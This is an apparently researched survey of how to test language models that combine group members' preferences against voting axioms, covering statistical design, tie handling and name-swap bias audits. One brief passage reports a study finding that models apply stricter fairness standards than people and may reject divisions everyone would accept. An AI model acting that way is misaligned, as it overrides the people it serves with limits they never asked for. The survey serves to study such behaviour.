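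The neutrality figures would look better under a less strict test. If each relabelling had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, 22% of profiles would fail at least once in 50 tries. Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that passing their test is much harder than giving one correct answer. The results still show that a network can copy a rule's results accurately without having its properties. But these were small networks built for voting, so the figures do not measure how often a language model would break the same axioms.

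### Answers that vary from run to run

The rule that one failure counts as a violation does not work for a model that samples its answers. If each rerun of the same prompt has a 10% chance of giving a different answer, then with 50 reruns per profile the model would fail on 99.5% of profiles, even if names had no effect.

The axioms therefore have to apply to probabilities. Let p(x | P) be the probability that the model chooses x when it receives profile P. The restated axioms are:

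- Anonymity: p(x | π(P)) = p(x | P) for every option x and every rearrangement π of the people.
- Neutrality: p(σ(x) | σ(P)) = p(x | P) for every option x and every relabelling σ.
- Monotonicity: p(x | P⁺) ≥ p(x | P), where P⁺ differs from P only in that someone has moved x up.

Pareto efficiency would require a model to choose a dominated option with probability zero. No finite number of runs can establish that, so testers can only report how often the model chooses a dominated option. To test consistency, testers must set a threshold in advance, such as the model choosing x for both groups in at least 80% of runs.

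Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, use this version of monotonicity. They study methods for training models on people's comparisons of answers and do not ask a model to choose for a group, but their way of counting violations is useful here. In one of their profiles, a voter ranks an answer higher and its probability falls from 0.59 to 0.45. They ignore changes smaller than 0.01 and count violations only among profiles in which one voter can shift an option's probability by at least that much. Depending on the settings, this left between 13 and 332 of their 1,399 profiles. They argue that a low violation rate is hardly reassuring if the only reason for it is that single voters rarely affect the result.

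Holliday and colleagues could calculate probabilities from formulas. With open-weight models, testers can often read the probabilities from the scores the model gives to each possible answer, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does. With other models, testers have to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, which is expensive. If the true probability is near one half, 50 runs of each version leave a standard error of 0.10 on the difference, which is too large to apply a threshold of 0.01.

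A tester can save computation by running each version only a few times on many profiles and comparing how often the answer changes. The tester then has to subtract the repeat baseline, which is how often the answer changes when exactly the same prompt runs again. Otherwise, ordinary randomness would count as favouritism.

The baseline should come from both versions of the prompt. Suppose a model chooses x 60% of the time and y 40% of the time, and swapping names makes this 90% and 10%. Two runs of the original differ 48% of the time, but an original and a swapped run differ only 42% of the time. Subtracting the original's baseline gives −6 points, although the swap moved the probability of x by 30 points. Reruns of the swapped prompt differ 18% of the time, so the average baseline is 33%, and the swap adds 9 points. In general, if p and q are the probabilities before and after the change,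 this method gives

½ Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))²,

which is zero if the change has no effect and positive if it has any.

### Scoring ties

A test that requires a single winner can penalize a model for something no aggregator could avoid, as in the tie between Ana and Ben. A model that settles their tie with a fair coin toss violates neither anonymity nor neutrality, but it still changes its answer in half of all reruns.

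One remedy is to let the model answer "tie" and name the tied options. The tester then compares sets, so {a, b} before a swap of names should still be {a, b} afterwards. This works only if the model recognises ties, and *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish preferences that settle a question from those that do not. A model that names one winner in a tied profile may have missed the tie, so it makes sense to report tied profiles separately.

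A tester can also choose group sizes that never force a tie. With three options and strict rankings, anonymity and neutrality conflict only when some relabelling of the options leaves the collection of ballots unchanged. Such a relabelling sorts the ballots into all pairs or all sets of three, so the number of people must be a multiple of two or three. With five or seven people, an aggregator that always names one winner can therefore satisfy both axioms. Particular rules can still produce ties, as plurality does when five first-place votes split 2–2–1.

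### How many profiles a test needs

Suppose identical reruns change 10% of a model's answers and swapped names change 14%. If the tester used 250 profiles for the reruns and another 250 for the swaps, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/250 + 0.14 × 0.86/250) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 9.7 points, so the 4-point gap proves nothing. It does not show that names have no effect either. If the true gap were 4 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 28% of the time.

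Testers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Each condition then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86)/0.04² ≈ 1,030

profiles. Halving the gap to be detected would roughly quadruple this number.

Using the same profiles in both conditions can greatly reduce the standard error of the difference, because the model's answers on close calls tend to change in both reruns and swaps. Suppose that among 250 profiles, 20 change in both conditions, 15 change only when the names are swapped, and 5 change only in the rerun. The totals are still 14% and 10%, but the 20 profiles that change in both cancel out. The standard error falls to 1.8 points, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Just under 400 profiles would then give 80% power to detect the difference.

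How much pairing helps depends on how often the same profiles change in both conditions. If this happens no more often than chance would produce, the standard error stays at 2.9 points. Testing many swaps on a few profiles does not replace testing more profiles, because 250 comparisons drawn from five profiles mostly measure the model's behavior on those five.

### Measuring how badly a rule breaks an axiom

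A violation rate counts a small violation and a complete reversal equally. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) offers finer measures, from 0 to 1, for aggregators that return a full ranking.

For independence, they remove one option at a time and compare the new ranking with the old ranking minus that option. The distance d between two rankings is the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one into the other. With m options, the score is

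σ_IIA = 1 − (sum of d over all m removals) / (m × (m − 1)(m − 2)/2).

The denominator is the total number of swaps if every removal reversed the whole ranking. In a 2022 Scottish council election with five candidates, it is 5 × 6 = 30. Borda scored 0.93 (two swaps over the five removals) and plurality scored 0.80 (six swaps).

Their other measure, σ_U, tests how far a result departs from majority preferences. It uses the pair of options whose order in the result has the least support among voters. If M is the share of voters who agree with that order, the score is M/(1 − M) when M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. In the same election, Plurality scored 0.44 because only about 31% of voters agreed with how it ordered one pair, while Borda scored 1. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, Borda most often had the highest score on both measures.

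Arrow's theorem still holds in this form. A rule is a dictatorship exactly when σ_IIA is 1 and σ_U is above 0 for every profile. A model whose rule is not a dictatorship must therefore fail at least one of these conditions, but the scores can show by how much. Sana and colleagues define the scores for rules that always return the same complete ranking without ties, so a tester who applies them to a language model would again have to subtract the variation between identical reruns. A high score does not prove that a model is fair, and Sana and colleagues avoid calling these fairness axioms. In an election for several seats, for example, following every majority can leave a large minority without a representative.

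### Measuring violations in free text

Bachmann and colleagues propose two ways to look for Pareto violations in free text without listing every possible answer.

One way to test for Pareto efficiency is to take the system's answer, sample other answers it could have given, and count how often one of them is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The test can miss improvements that aren't in the sample. If 2% of the possible answers are improvements of this kind, 50 random samples have a 64% chance of including at least one. The people affected can also suggest alternatives, which may find improvements in fewer tries than random sampling.

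The other way, which Bachmann and colleagues consider more practical, is to run the request again without anyone's preferences and compare the two answers. If nobody prefers the answer produced with the preferences and someone prefers the one produced without them, the group's input has made the answer worse. This takes only one comparison per case, but it misses every violation in which only a third answer would have been better. Neither method can show that a model is Pareto efficient.

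Both methods also need a judgment of which answer each person prefers. Asking the people is best. In a simulated test, the tester can start from numerical ratings, write messages that express them, and keep the ratings hidden from the model. The ratings then determine each person's preference, provided the messages express them accurately.

Free text also makes the other axioms harder to test, because changing the wording can change the meaning. Swapping the names in "Ana wants to go where her brother Ben works" changes who works there as well as who holds the view. Terragni reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of language tasks on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, of which 18% failed on average. But when the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real. Newer models may fail less often, but a badly made change can still produce false alarms. It is therefore worth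 testing structured ballots first and checking a sample of the free-text failures by hand.

### Several axioms at once

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested several voting axioms together on a language model that combines a group's preferences, though some come close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests six axioms, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, but on models' own choices. All but one of its open-weight models favoured the first option in a list to some degree. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also tests models' own choices, and for one axiom it asks each question twice, with the two options in opposite orders. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) has models divide goods and money among people. It judges the results by Pareto efficiency and by standards such as envy-freeness (nobody prefers another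 person's share), but does not test voting axioms. Du studies group recommendations, but varies who may choose the rule.

Separate tests of single axioms cannot fill this gap, because a result on one axiom can change the meaning of a result on another. Testing Pareto efficiency on the same profiles would help to show whether a model with perfect anonymity is ignoring everyone, and testing the Condorcet principle would help to show whether a model breaches consistency because it follows majorities. But a joint study would need stricter significance thresholds. If a model satisfies every axiom tested and a study runs five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false violation is 23%. Using a 1% level for each test brings this below 5%.

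## Whether models can apply a stated rule, and what they do without one

A model that breaks an axiom may have made an arithmetic mistake, or it may have followed a method that breaks the axiom even when applied correctly. Telling the model which rule to use helps distinguish these cases, because any wrong answer is then a mistake in applying that rule.

### Applying a rule to small and large groups

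For *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile made up 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people, with random ratings of 5, 10, 25 or 50 options, so each group had between 10 and 400 ratings. They tested four models small enough to run on a local computer. For each group, they described one of four rules and asked for the winner. The rules were the additive rule, the least-misery rule, approval voting (which here counts the ratings above a threshold) and "most pleasure" (which chooses the option with the highest single rating).

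Phi-4, the largest of the four, was right for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 for 56% each. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, but every model did worse with 100 or more. Across the models, accuracy was 82% for most pleasure, 69% for approval voting, 62% for the additive rule and 58% for the least-misery rule.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the models applied the rules, because several options often tied and the researchers accepted any answer that included at least one correct option. With eight people and 50 options, more than half of the options would typically have a top rating from somebody, so even a random guess would usually be right under the "most pleasure" rule. Unlike Phi-4, Mistral also gained from listing too many options, an average of 3.8 when the correct list had 2.9.

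The layout of the ratings mattered as well. The table shows Phi-4's accuracy on groups with 50 options.

| Number of ratings | One list per option | One list per person | Table with a row per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

The difference is probably because a list per option puts the numbers that a rule adds or compares next to each other, while with a list per person the model has to collect them from several places. People usually submit their preferences individually, so pasting them into a prompt unchanged produces a list per person, the layout that did worst in the larger groups.

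Adding three solved examples to the prompt helped much more than any layout. The examples raised Phi-4's accuracy on these groups from 57% to 85%, and with 400 ratings they still raised it to 71%. Asking for an explanation or replacing the anonymous options with film titles made little difference.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which studies how models count items in a text, suggests why the number of ratings matters. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − γ)ᴺ. With a 1% chance of error per rating, a model would read 10 ratings correctly 90% of the time, 100 ratings 37% of the time and 400 ratings 2% of the time. Accuracy in choosing a winner should fall more slowly, because one misread rating often leaves the winner unchanged. In the counting tests, letting models reason before they answered raised accuracy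 by 28 to 63 percentage points, but they still did worse when the count was large and the text was long.

Newer models apply simple rules very well, at least to small groups. Du told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to apply the additive and least-misery rules to 250 profiles each, and they were right in all 1,500 trials. The correct option differed between the two rules in every profile, so a model could not get both right by using the same method. Each model made no errors in 500 trials, so its error rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

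However, Du's profiles had only ten ratings, the smallest size in the earlier study, and Phi-4 was nearly perfect at that size too, so Du's result does not show that newer models can handle 400 ratings. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested four fairly recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on harder problems, such as matching two sets of people so that no two of them would rather leave their partners for each other. Accuracy fell rapidly as the number of people grew, even when a solution was guaranteed to exist. Adding up ratings is much simpler, but it makes sense to test a model on as many ratings as a large group would produce before using it for one.

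### Knowing how a rule behaves

A model can add up Borda points correctly without knowing the general properties of the Borda count, such as that it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peters (2026), in *Social Choice Quiz Results*, tested models' knowledge of such properties with 25 multiple-choice questions, many of which had several correct options. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 right, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12 each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 5.

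One question asked which of six voting rules satisfy participation, and eight of the eleven runs gave the correct answer, plurality and Borda. Another asked how many times voters must be asked "which of these options do you like best?" to find the instant-runoff winner among m options with n voters. Ten of the eleven runs answered that the number grows in proportion to n × m. In fact, a number proportional to n × log m is enough, because after each elimination only the eliminated option's supporters need to be asked again, and an option eliminated when k remain has at most n/k supporters.

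Peters put all the questions into one prompt, so some of the models' mistakes may come from mixing up the questions. The models were older than those Du tested, and current ones may well score higher. Because the two tests used different models, they do not show that any one model is good at counting and bad at theory. A delegator who asks a model which axioms a rule satisfies should still check the answer, even if the same model has just applied the rule perfectly.

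### When nobody names a rule

Du's main experiment gave the same three models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 profiles had random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10. The other half used ratings from MovieLens, a collection of people's film ratings, on a scale from half a star to five stars. In 1,200 profiles the additive and least-misery rules chose different options, and the remaining 800 served as controls. Each model saw every profile under three conditions, which produced 18,000 responses:

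- **No instruction:** the user asked for a recommendation and did not mention how to combine the ratings.
- **User keeps the choice:** the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask first if reasonable methods could give different answers.
- **Model gets the choice:** the user let the model pick a reasonable method and asked for a brief explanation.

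When the two rules disagreed and the user gave no instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a single option 93.3% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 97.9%. People who simply ask for a recommendation will therefore usually get one without being asked how to combine their preferences. When the user kept the final decision, the models recommended a single option in only one of 3,600 responses. They nearly always explained which option each method would produce and asked the user to decide. When the user left the decision to the models, the models always recommended one option.

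In the controls, all three models usually recommended an option when both people had the same favourite and the user kept the choice of method, so they were not simply refusing to recommend anything. GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time, Claude Sonnet 5 98.5% of the time and Qwen 3.6 Plus 82.8%. When the two people had different favourites but both rules chose the same option, the rate fell to 65.3% for Claude, 20.3% for Qwen and 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate is defensible, because a third reasonable rule could have chosen another option.

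The next table covers only the profiles on which the two rules disagreed. The first number in each cell is the percentage of recommendations that matched the additive rule, and the second is the percentage that matched the least-misery rule. When the two do not add up to 100, the difference is due to recommendations that matched neither rule or to rounding.

| Model | Ratings | No instruction | Model gets the choice |
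|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Random | 95.5 / 4.5 | 79.2 / 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Films | 55.6 / 44.4 | 58.3 / 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Random | 43.9 / 54.2 | 52.8 / 44.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Films | 26.9 / 73.1 | 40.5 / 59.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Random | 59.2 / 40.8 | 81.0 / 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Films | 60.9 / 39.1 | 86.0 / 14.0 |

The models have different defaults. On the film ratings, when the models could choose the rule, Qwen matched the additive rule in 86.0% of profiles and Claude in 40.5%, so they recommended different films in at least 45.5% of profiles. Two people who switch from one model to the other could get a different recommendation even though their preferences haven't changed.

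The defaults also depend on the data. Without an instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost purely additive on the random ratings but was close to evenly split on the film ratings. The reason is unclear from this experiment. Real film ratings may be closer together, so that the additive winner often leads by very little, but the two sets also used different scales, which could have affected the result.

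Letting the models choose the method made Claude and Qwen favour the additive rule more on both sets of ratings. It made GPT-5.6 Sol favour the rule less on the random ratings, with no clear change on the film ratings. This condition also asked for an explanation, so having to explain the method may have contributed to the shifts as much as being allowed to choose it.

### How close the two rules can be

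In Du's case with two people and options A to E, the winner depends on the rule. Option C, rated 1 and 9, wins under the additive rule, while D, rated 4 by both people, wins under the least-misery rule.

A group could also compromise between the two rules by giving weight λ to an option's lowest rating and weight 1 − λ to its average rating. The scores of C and D are then

C: 5(1 − λ) + 1λ = 5 − 4λ

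D: 4(1 − λ) + 4λ = 4.

D wins if λ is greater than ¼. The ratings don't determine whether λ should be 0.2 or 0.3, so someone has to decide how much the less satisfied person should count.

With no instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended C because it had the highest total. When the user kept the choice, GPT-5.6 Sol presented C and D as the results of the two methods and asked which to use. When the user left the choice to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen justified C by its combined ratings, and Claude justified D by its lowest rating.

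A match with a rule does not prove that the model followed it. Option C also has the highest single rating, so the "most pleasure" rule would choose it too, while multiplying the two people's ratings would instead favour D, by 16 to 9. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* earlier compared models' top ten recommendations with those of four known rules, and its comparisons have the same limitation. The reasons a model gives do not prove which rule it followed either, since they can be wrong or missing.

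### Reruns and everyday wording

Du also ran the same prompt twice on 250 profiles where the two rules disagreed. The prompt did not say who should choose the method. Du then presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurants or of trips. The table shows how often the recommendation changed.

| Model | Same prompt again | Restaurants | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
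| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

The first column is the repeat baseline, which is how often a model's recommendation changed when it was asked the same question again. A voting rule with no random element would score zero, so none of the models was applying a single fixed rule to the ratings. Claude's recommendation changed in one case out of five, so someone who dislikes the result has a fair chance of getting a different one by asking again.

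Restaurant wording raised the change rate by 7.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 12.8) and 7.6 points for Qwen (about 1.6 to 13.6). These intervals treat the samples as independent, and both exclude zero, so the wording probably had some effect on both models. Travel wording had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, Claude's figures don't rule out an effect of wording, because the baseline comes only from the abstract prompt.

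Other studies have found that models fill gaps in their instructions without mentioning it. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), a study of how models divide resources, reports that the standard of fairness a model applies depends on the framing of the decision, even if the model never states a standard. Models also apply a stricter standard than people do, so they may reject a division that everyone involved would have accepted.

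*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* asked models which of two bundles of items a person would prefer when the person had ranked only single items and that ranking did not determine the answer. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the higher-ranked best item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. Offering "not enough information" as an answer made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting such cases on a related task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sometimes chose that answer when the information was sufficient. An instruction to ask before deciding can likewise lead a model to ask when it already has enough information, and Du's controls, in which the rules agree, are a good way to check for this.

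### Five criteria in place of five voters

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when a stated rule is designed to leave a conflict unresolved. Its benchmark, TradeoffBench, compares two responses to the same question on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Each of these five criteria favours response A, favours response B or rates them equal, much like a voter who votes for A, votes for B or abstains.

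The models had to apply a strict form of the Pareto principle, under which a response wins only if at least one criterion favours it and none favours the other. If the criteria conflict, the winner is undetermined, and the models had to say so. The instructions banned majority voting, weights and priorities. In the main test, the models saw only the five results, without the responses or the names of the criteria, so they could not misread a response or decide that correctness mattered most.

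Six open-weight models, run without a reasoning step, got every case right when the criteria did not conflict. But in the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they named a winner anyway between 9% (Mistral Small) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time. Pan and colleagues reran the test with the labels A and B swapped to see which choices depended on the response and which on its label. Across the six models, 577 choices favoured the same response in both runs, and all of them followed the banned majority rule.

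This is strong evidence that the models were counting criteria, but it covers only part of their mistakes. In another 855 cases a model chose A both times, and in 1,652 it named a winner in only one of the two orders. When equally many criteria favoured each side, no model chose the same response after the labels were swapped. The 577 choices come from 282 different pairs of responses, because several models often made the same choice on the same pair.

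When the models received exact results, reasoning almost eliminated the error of naming a winner despite a conflict. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns, of which 180 contain a conflict, using both orders, three layouts and three random seeds. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflicts (21%) without reasoning and in 2 with it. In those two cases, Qwen3-8B missed a criterion, and EXAONE 4.0 identified a four-to-one conflict but still gave the majority's answer.

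Layout mattered here, as it had for Phi-4. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when the results appeared as words, 28% when they were positive and negative numbers, and 8% when they were in a table with one row per criterion. So a model's failure to follow a rule in one layout is weak evidence about how it will do in another.

Reasoning helps less when the model must first judge the responses itself. Given the response text and the explicit rule, Qwen3-8B still named a winner in 84 of 400 conflicts, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B did so in 31. GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake. But when the instructions left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts, 119 times without stating its assumption. Like Du's models, it could hold back when told to but often did not on its own.

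A model can apply the rule correctly to the wrong inputs. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of answers on which four people all agreed about how the criteria conflicted. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable responses. In all 16, the verdict followed from the model's own judgments on the criteria, but those judgments did not include the conflict that the four people had seen.

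The same happens without any language model. Pan and colleagues tried to predict 2,707 overall judgments by human raters, applying the strict rule to ratings on separate criteria. The rule got 16 judgments wrong when it used the rater's own ratings and 780 wrong when it used the average of three other people's ratings. This suggests that, in a group decision, guessing what one member wants from what the others said can be unreliable.

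### Why criteria are not quite voters

TradeoffBench is weaker evidence about group decisions than the comparison with five voters might suggest, because the models broke an instruction but not necessarily a voting axiom. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and a strong form of monotonicity, under which one extra vote always breaks a tie. If the five criteria had been five people and majority voting had been allowed, following the majority would have been sensible.

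Criteria also need not be weighted equally. Five friends can reasonably demand anonymity, but nobody is wronged if correctness counts for more than brevity. Suppose four criteria favour A and one favours B. With equal weights, A leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the criterion favouring B has weight 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, B leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Either set of weights may suit some purpose, but giving one friend six times the weight of each of the others would be much harder to justify.

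Finally, a comparison of two responses cannot produce a cycle or test independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it has no ratings to show how strongly anyone feels. But a model working with a group would probably still tend to settle an open conflict by counting sides, even when the group has asked it not to.

### Efficiency against equality

In a different kind of test, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models distribute a long series of tasks among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Each task counted as a benefit to whoever received it. Giving most tasks to the strongest recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out was more equal. The score was

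(1 − Gini) × return,

where the Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone gets the same number of tasks, towards 1, when one recipient gets nearly all of them. The return is the number of correct answers relative to their cost.

Of the 20 models, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 30.1, and GPT-5 lowest, at 18.0. A simple rule scored 36.5 by giving each task to whoever had received the fewest, with ties going to the recipient with the best return. Choosing recipients at random scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the models.

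Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency over equality by default. The models did distribute tasks less equally than random choice did, but they were not very good at pursuing efficiency. Their returns ranged from 35 to 69, while a rule designed for efficiency reached 122. Some models relied too heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start and too little on how the recipients performed.

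As in Du's experiment, the balance between equality and efficiency shifted with the prompt. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence, its equality score (1 − Gini) fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised equality by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested and usually reduced efficiency somewhat. The recipients expressed no preferences, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would respect a voting axiom. The results are still another reason to compare a model with a simple fixed rule before trusting it to balance equality and efficiency itself.

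## Testing whether the names and status of group members change the result

When nobody specifies a voting rule, a model may also give some people more influence than others. Its recommendation could depend on whether the same ratings belong to Ana or Ben, or to a manager or an intern. A name-swap test checks for this by exchanging only the names beside the ballots. It compares how often the answer changes after the swap with how often it changes when the same prompt is repeated.

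The change rate shows whether names matter but not who benefits. Suppose Ana's ballot favours x, Ben's favours y, and the model chooses x in 60% of runs and y in 40%. After the names are swapped, Ben's ballot favours x and Ana's favours y, and the model chooses each option in 50% of runs. Across the two versions, Ana gets her favourite in an average of 55% of runs and Ben in 45%, an advantage of 10 percentage points for the name Ana. A bias towards x or towards the first ballot would help Ana in one version and Ben in the other, so it would cancel out in these averages.

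### Names, demographic cues and credentials

A name can carry several kinds of information, and a tester should vary them separately.

| What changes | Example | What a systematic change in the result means |
|---|---|---|
| A bare name | Emma becomes Alice | The model violates anonymity |
| A demographic cue | Emma becomes James, or "woman" becomes "man" | The model violates anonymity, unless it had to guess part of someone's preferences |
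| A credential | The titles "manager" and "intern" trade places | It depends on the weights the delegator gave to the roles |

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency department triage, uses a design that would also suit tests of group decisions. One version changes "female" to "male" but keeps the patient's name, Keisha. Another replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, a name from the same gender and race pool. A third removes the name and gender but keeps the age. If changing the name affects results as much as changing the gender, the model is probably reacting to individual names more than to gender.

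Demographic cues are harder to interpret when the preferences are incomplete. Deldjoo and di Noia (2024) object in *CFaiRLLM* that earlier audits of recommendations for single users treated any change after a demographic cue as bias, although some changes may reflect what the person really wants. The cue should make no difference when everyone has rated every option, because the model has no preferences left to guess. But if someone writes only "somewhere fun", the model has to guess, and it may use that person's age or gender to do so. This is another reason to test complete ballots first.

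Swapping credentials between group members may change the correct result. Suppose the delegator gives a manager two votes and everyone else one. The manager and one colleague want Thai food, and two others want Indian, so Thai wins by 3 to 2. If the manager's title moves to someone who wants Indian food, Indian should win by 3 to 2, and a model that still recommends Thai is wrong. If the delegator told the model to count everyone equally, moving the title should not change the result. If the delegator said nothing about roles, a change shows that the model gave the manager extra influence without being asked, whether or not unequal weights would have been justified.

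The format of the prompt should stay the same throughout, because a tester who changes the names and the format together cannot tell which one changed the answer. The chat interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate roles for different users, so everyone's messages went into one block of text. They tried three ways of marking who was speaking: the name followed by "says", the name followed by a colon, and tags around each message.

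In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), AI agents could still favour members of their own group after the researchers hid the group labels, because the agents remembered which group each named individual belonged to. When the researchers gave the same candidates new random names, the favouritism fell to about zero on every model. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might also recognise people by name, so the tester should turn its memory off.

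### How much direct evidence exists

There is very little direct evidence. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have swapped group members' names while keeping the full set of preferences fixed and reported how often a model's recommendation changed.

The possible exception is Antonela Tommasel's *Fairness Matters* (2024), which examined group recommendations written by language models. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *LLMs Impact Group Recommendation Fairness*, Tommasel found that group members' sensitive attributes interacted with the models to affect the recommendations. This summary leaves out effect sizes and whether people's preferences stayed the same when the attributes changed. The finding is a reason to run the test, but it does not show that models violate anonymity.

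More recent studies of group recommendation do not test whether members' identities affect the result. *Consensus vs. Dissent* uses a table of ratings and does not vary who the members are. Du labels the two people only "You" and "Other" and does not swap the labels.

Even the labels "You" and "Other" could affect the result. Whenever the additive and least-misery rules pick different winners for two people, one person prefers the additive winner and the other prefers the least-misery winner. In the case with options A to E, "Other" prefers C, the additive winner, while "You" prefers D. A model that always sided with "You" would therefore match the additive rule in about half of Du's random profiles. Claude Sonnet 5 matched it roughly that often, which is consistent with favouring the person asking but does not show it. Rerunning the same profiles with the labels swapped would settle the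 question.

The closest direct test with several named people concerns their needs instead of their preferences. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. Each person's name signalled one of four racial or ethnic groups and one of two genders, with five full names for each combination.

When the appeals differed only in the names, most models almost always gave everyone the same amount. The clearest exception, Grok 4.20, did so in only 32–38% of the cases that varied race, alone or together with gender. Lukk then paired the names with different stories, balanced so that no group consistently had the more persuasive ones. The median model divided the money equally in only 2% of the cases that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The average gap between white people and the other groups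 rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

The larger gaps may come partly from chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, which gives an average above zero even if names have no effect. Chance also matters more when the stories differ, because the amounts vary more. The gaps are small compared with the extra $795 that people whose hardship had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received if they said they were taking steps to change.

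The direction of the bias depended on the task. When models rated one appeal at a time on a five-point scale, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants also scored slightly higher. When models ranked several appeals together, Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower than white applicants. A test that rates people individually may therefore not predict how a model will treat them when it ranks them together.

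Lukk suggests that the models may split equally because they recognise a bias test, because the prompt resembles tests in their training data, or because they treat identical appeals identically. A name-swap test on a group decision is less obviously a bias test, provided that the members want different things and each conversation contains only one version of the prompt.

### Groups electing a leader

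Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, compared human groups with matching groups of models. They recruited 748 people and put them in 187 groups of four, half of them men where possible. Each group discussed the survival exercise Lost at Sea and then elected a leader, whose score on a further task helped determine everyone's pay. In 88 groups, people saw each other's chosen names, avatars and pronouns. In the other 99, they saw only random animal aliases such as "Bear" and "Cat".

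Each person first rated, from 0 to 10, how much they wanted to lead, and the two most willing became candidates. Everyone then ranked the candidates, and a fixed head-to-head majority rule determined the winner, with the Borda count breaking ties. All members also did the leader's task individually, so the researchers knew who would have been the best choice.

In the simulation, each model played every person in turn. It received that person's profile and survey answers, read the human group's discussion, then nominated itself and voted. In the alias condition, the model still had its own person's profile but saw only aliases for the others. Another version, run with the same 99 groups, also removed the profiles.

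In the table, the first number is the percentage of groups that elected a man. The second is how far the elected leader scored below the best member, as a percentage.

| Who voted | Names visible | Aliases | Aliases and no profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 / 14.5 | 55 / 10.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 / 10.7 | 58 / 9.3 | 59 / 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 / 8.0 | 59 / 9.5 | 54 / 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57 / 2.0 | 73 / 4.2 | 52 / 6.1 |
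| Gemma 3 27B | 58 / 12.5 | 55 / 11.0 | 51 / 12.9 |

Men and women performed about equally well on the leader's task, so their scores did not justify electing more men. People elected significantly more men than an even split would produce when names were visible, but not when aliases replaced them. The share of male leaders was 10 percentage points lower with aliases, but the 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about −4 to 24, so chance could explain it.

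Gemini chose the same leader as the human group in 46% of groups with visible names, compared with 25% for random choice. GPT also matched the human choices more often than chance. Both matched them less often under aliases, where their agreement was significant only when the people had elected a man. Without profiles, both did no better than chance. Gemma matched the human choices least often of the four models and changed little between conditions.

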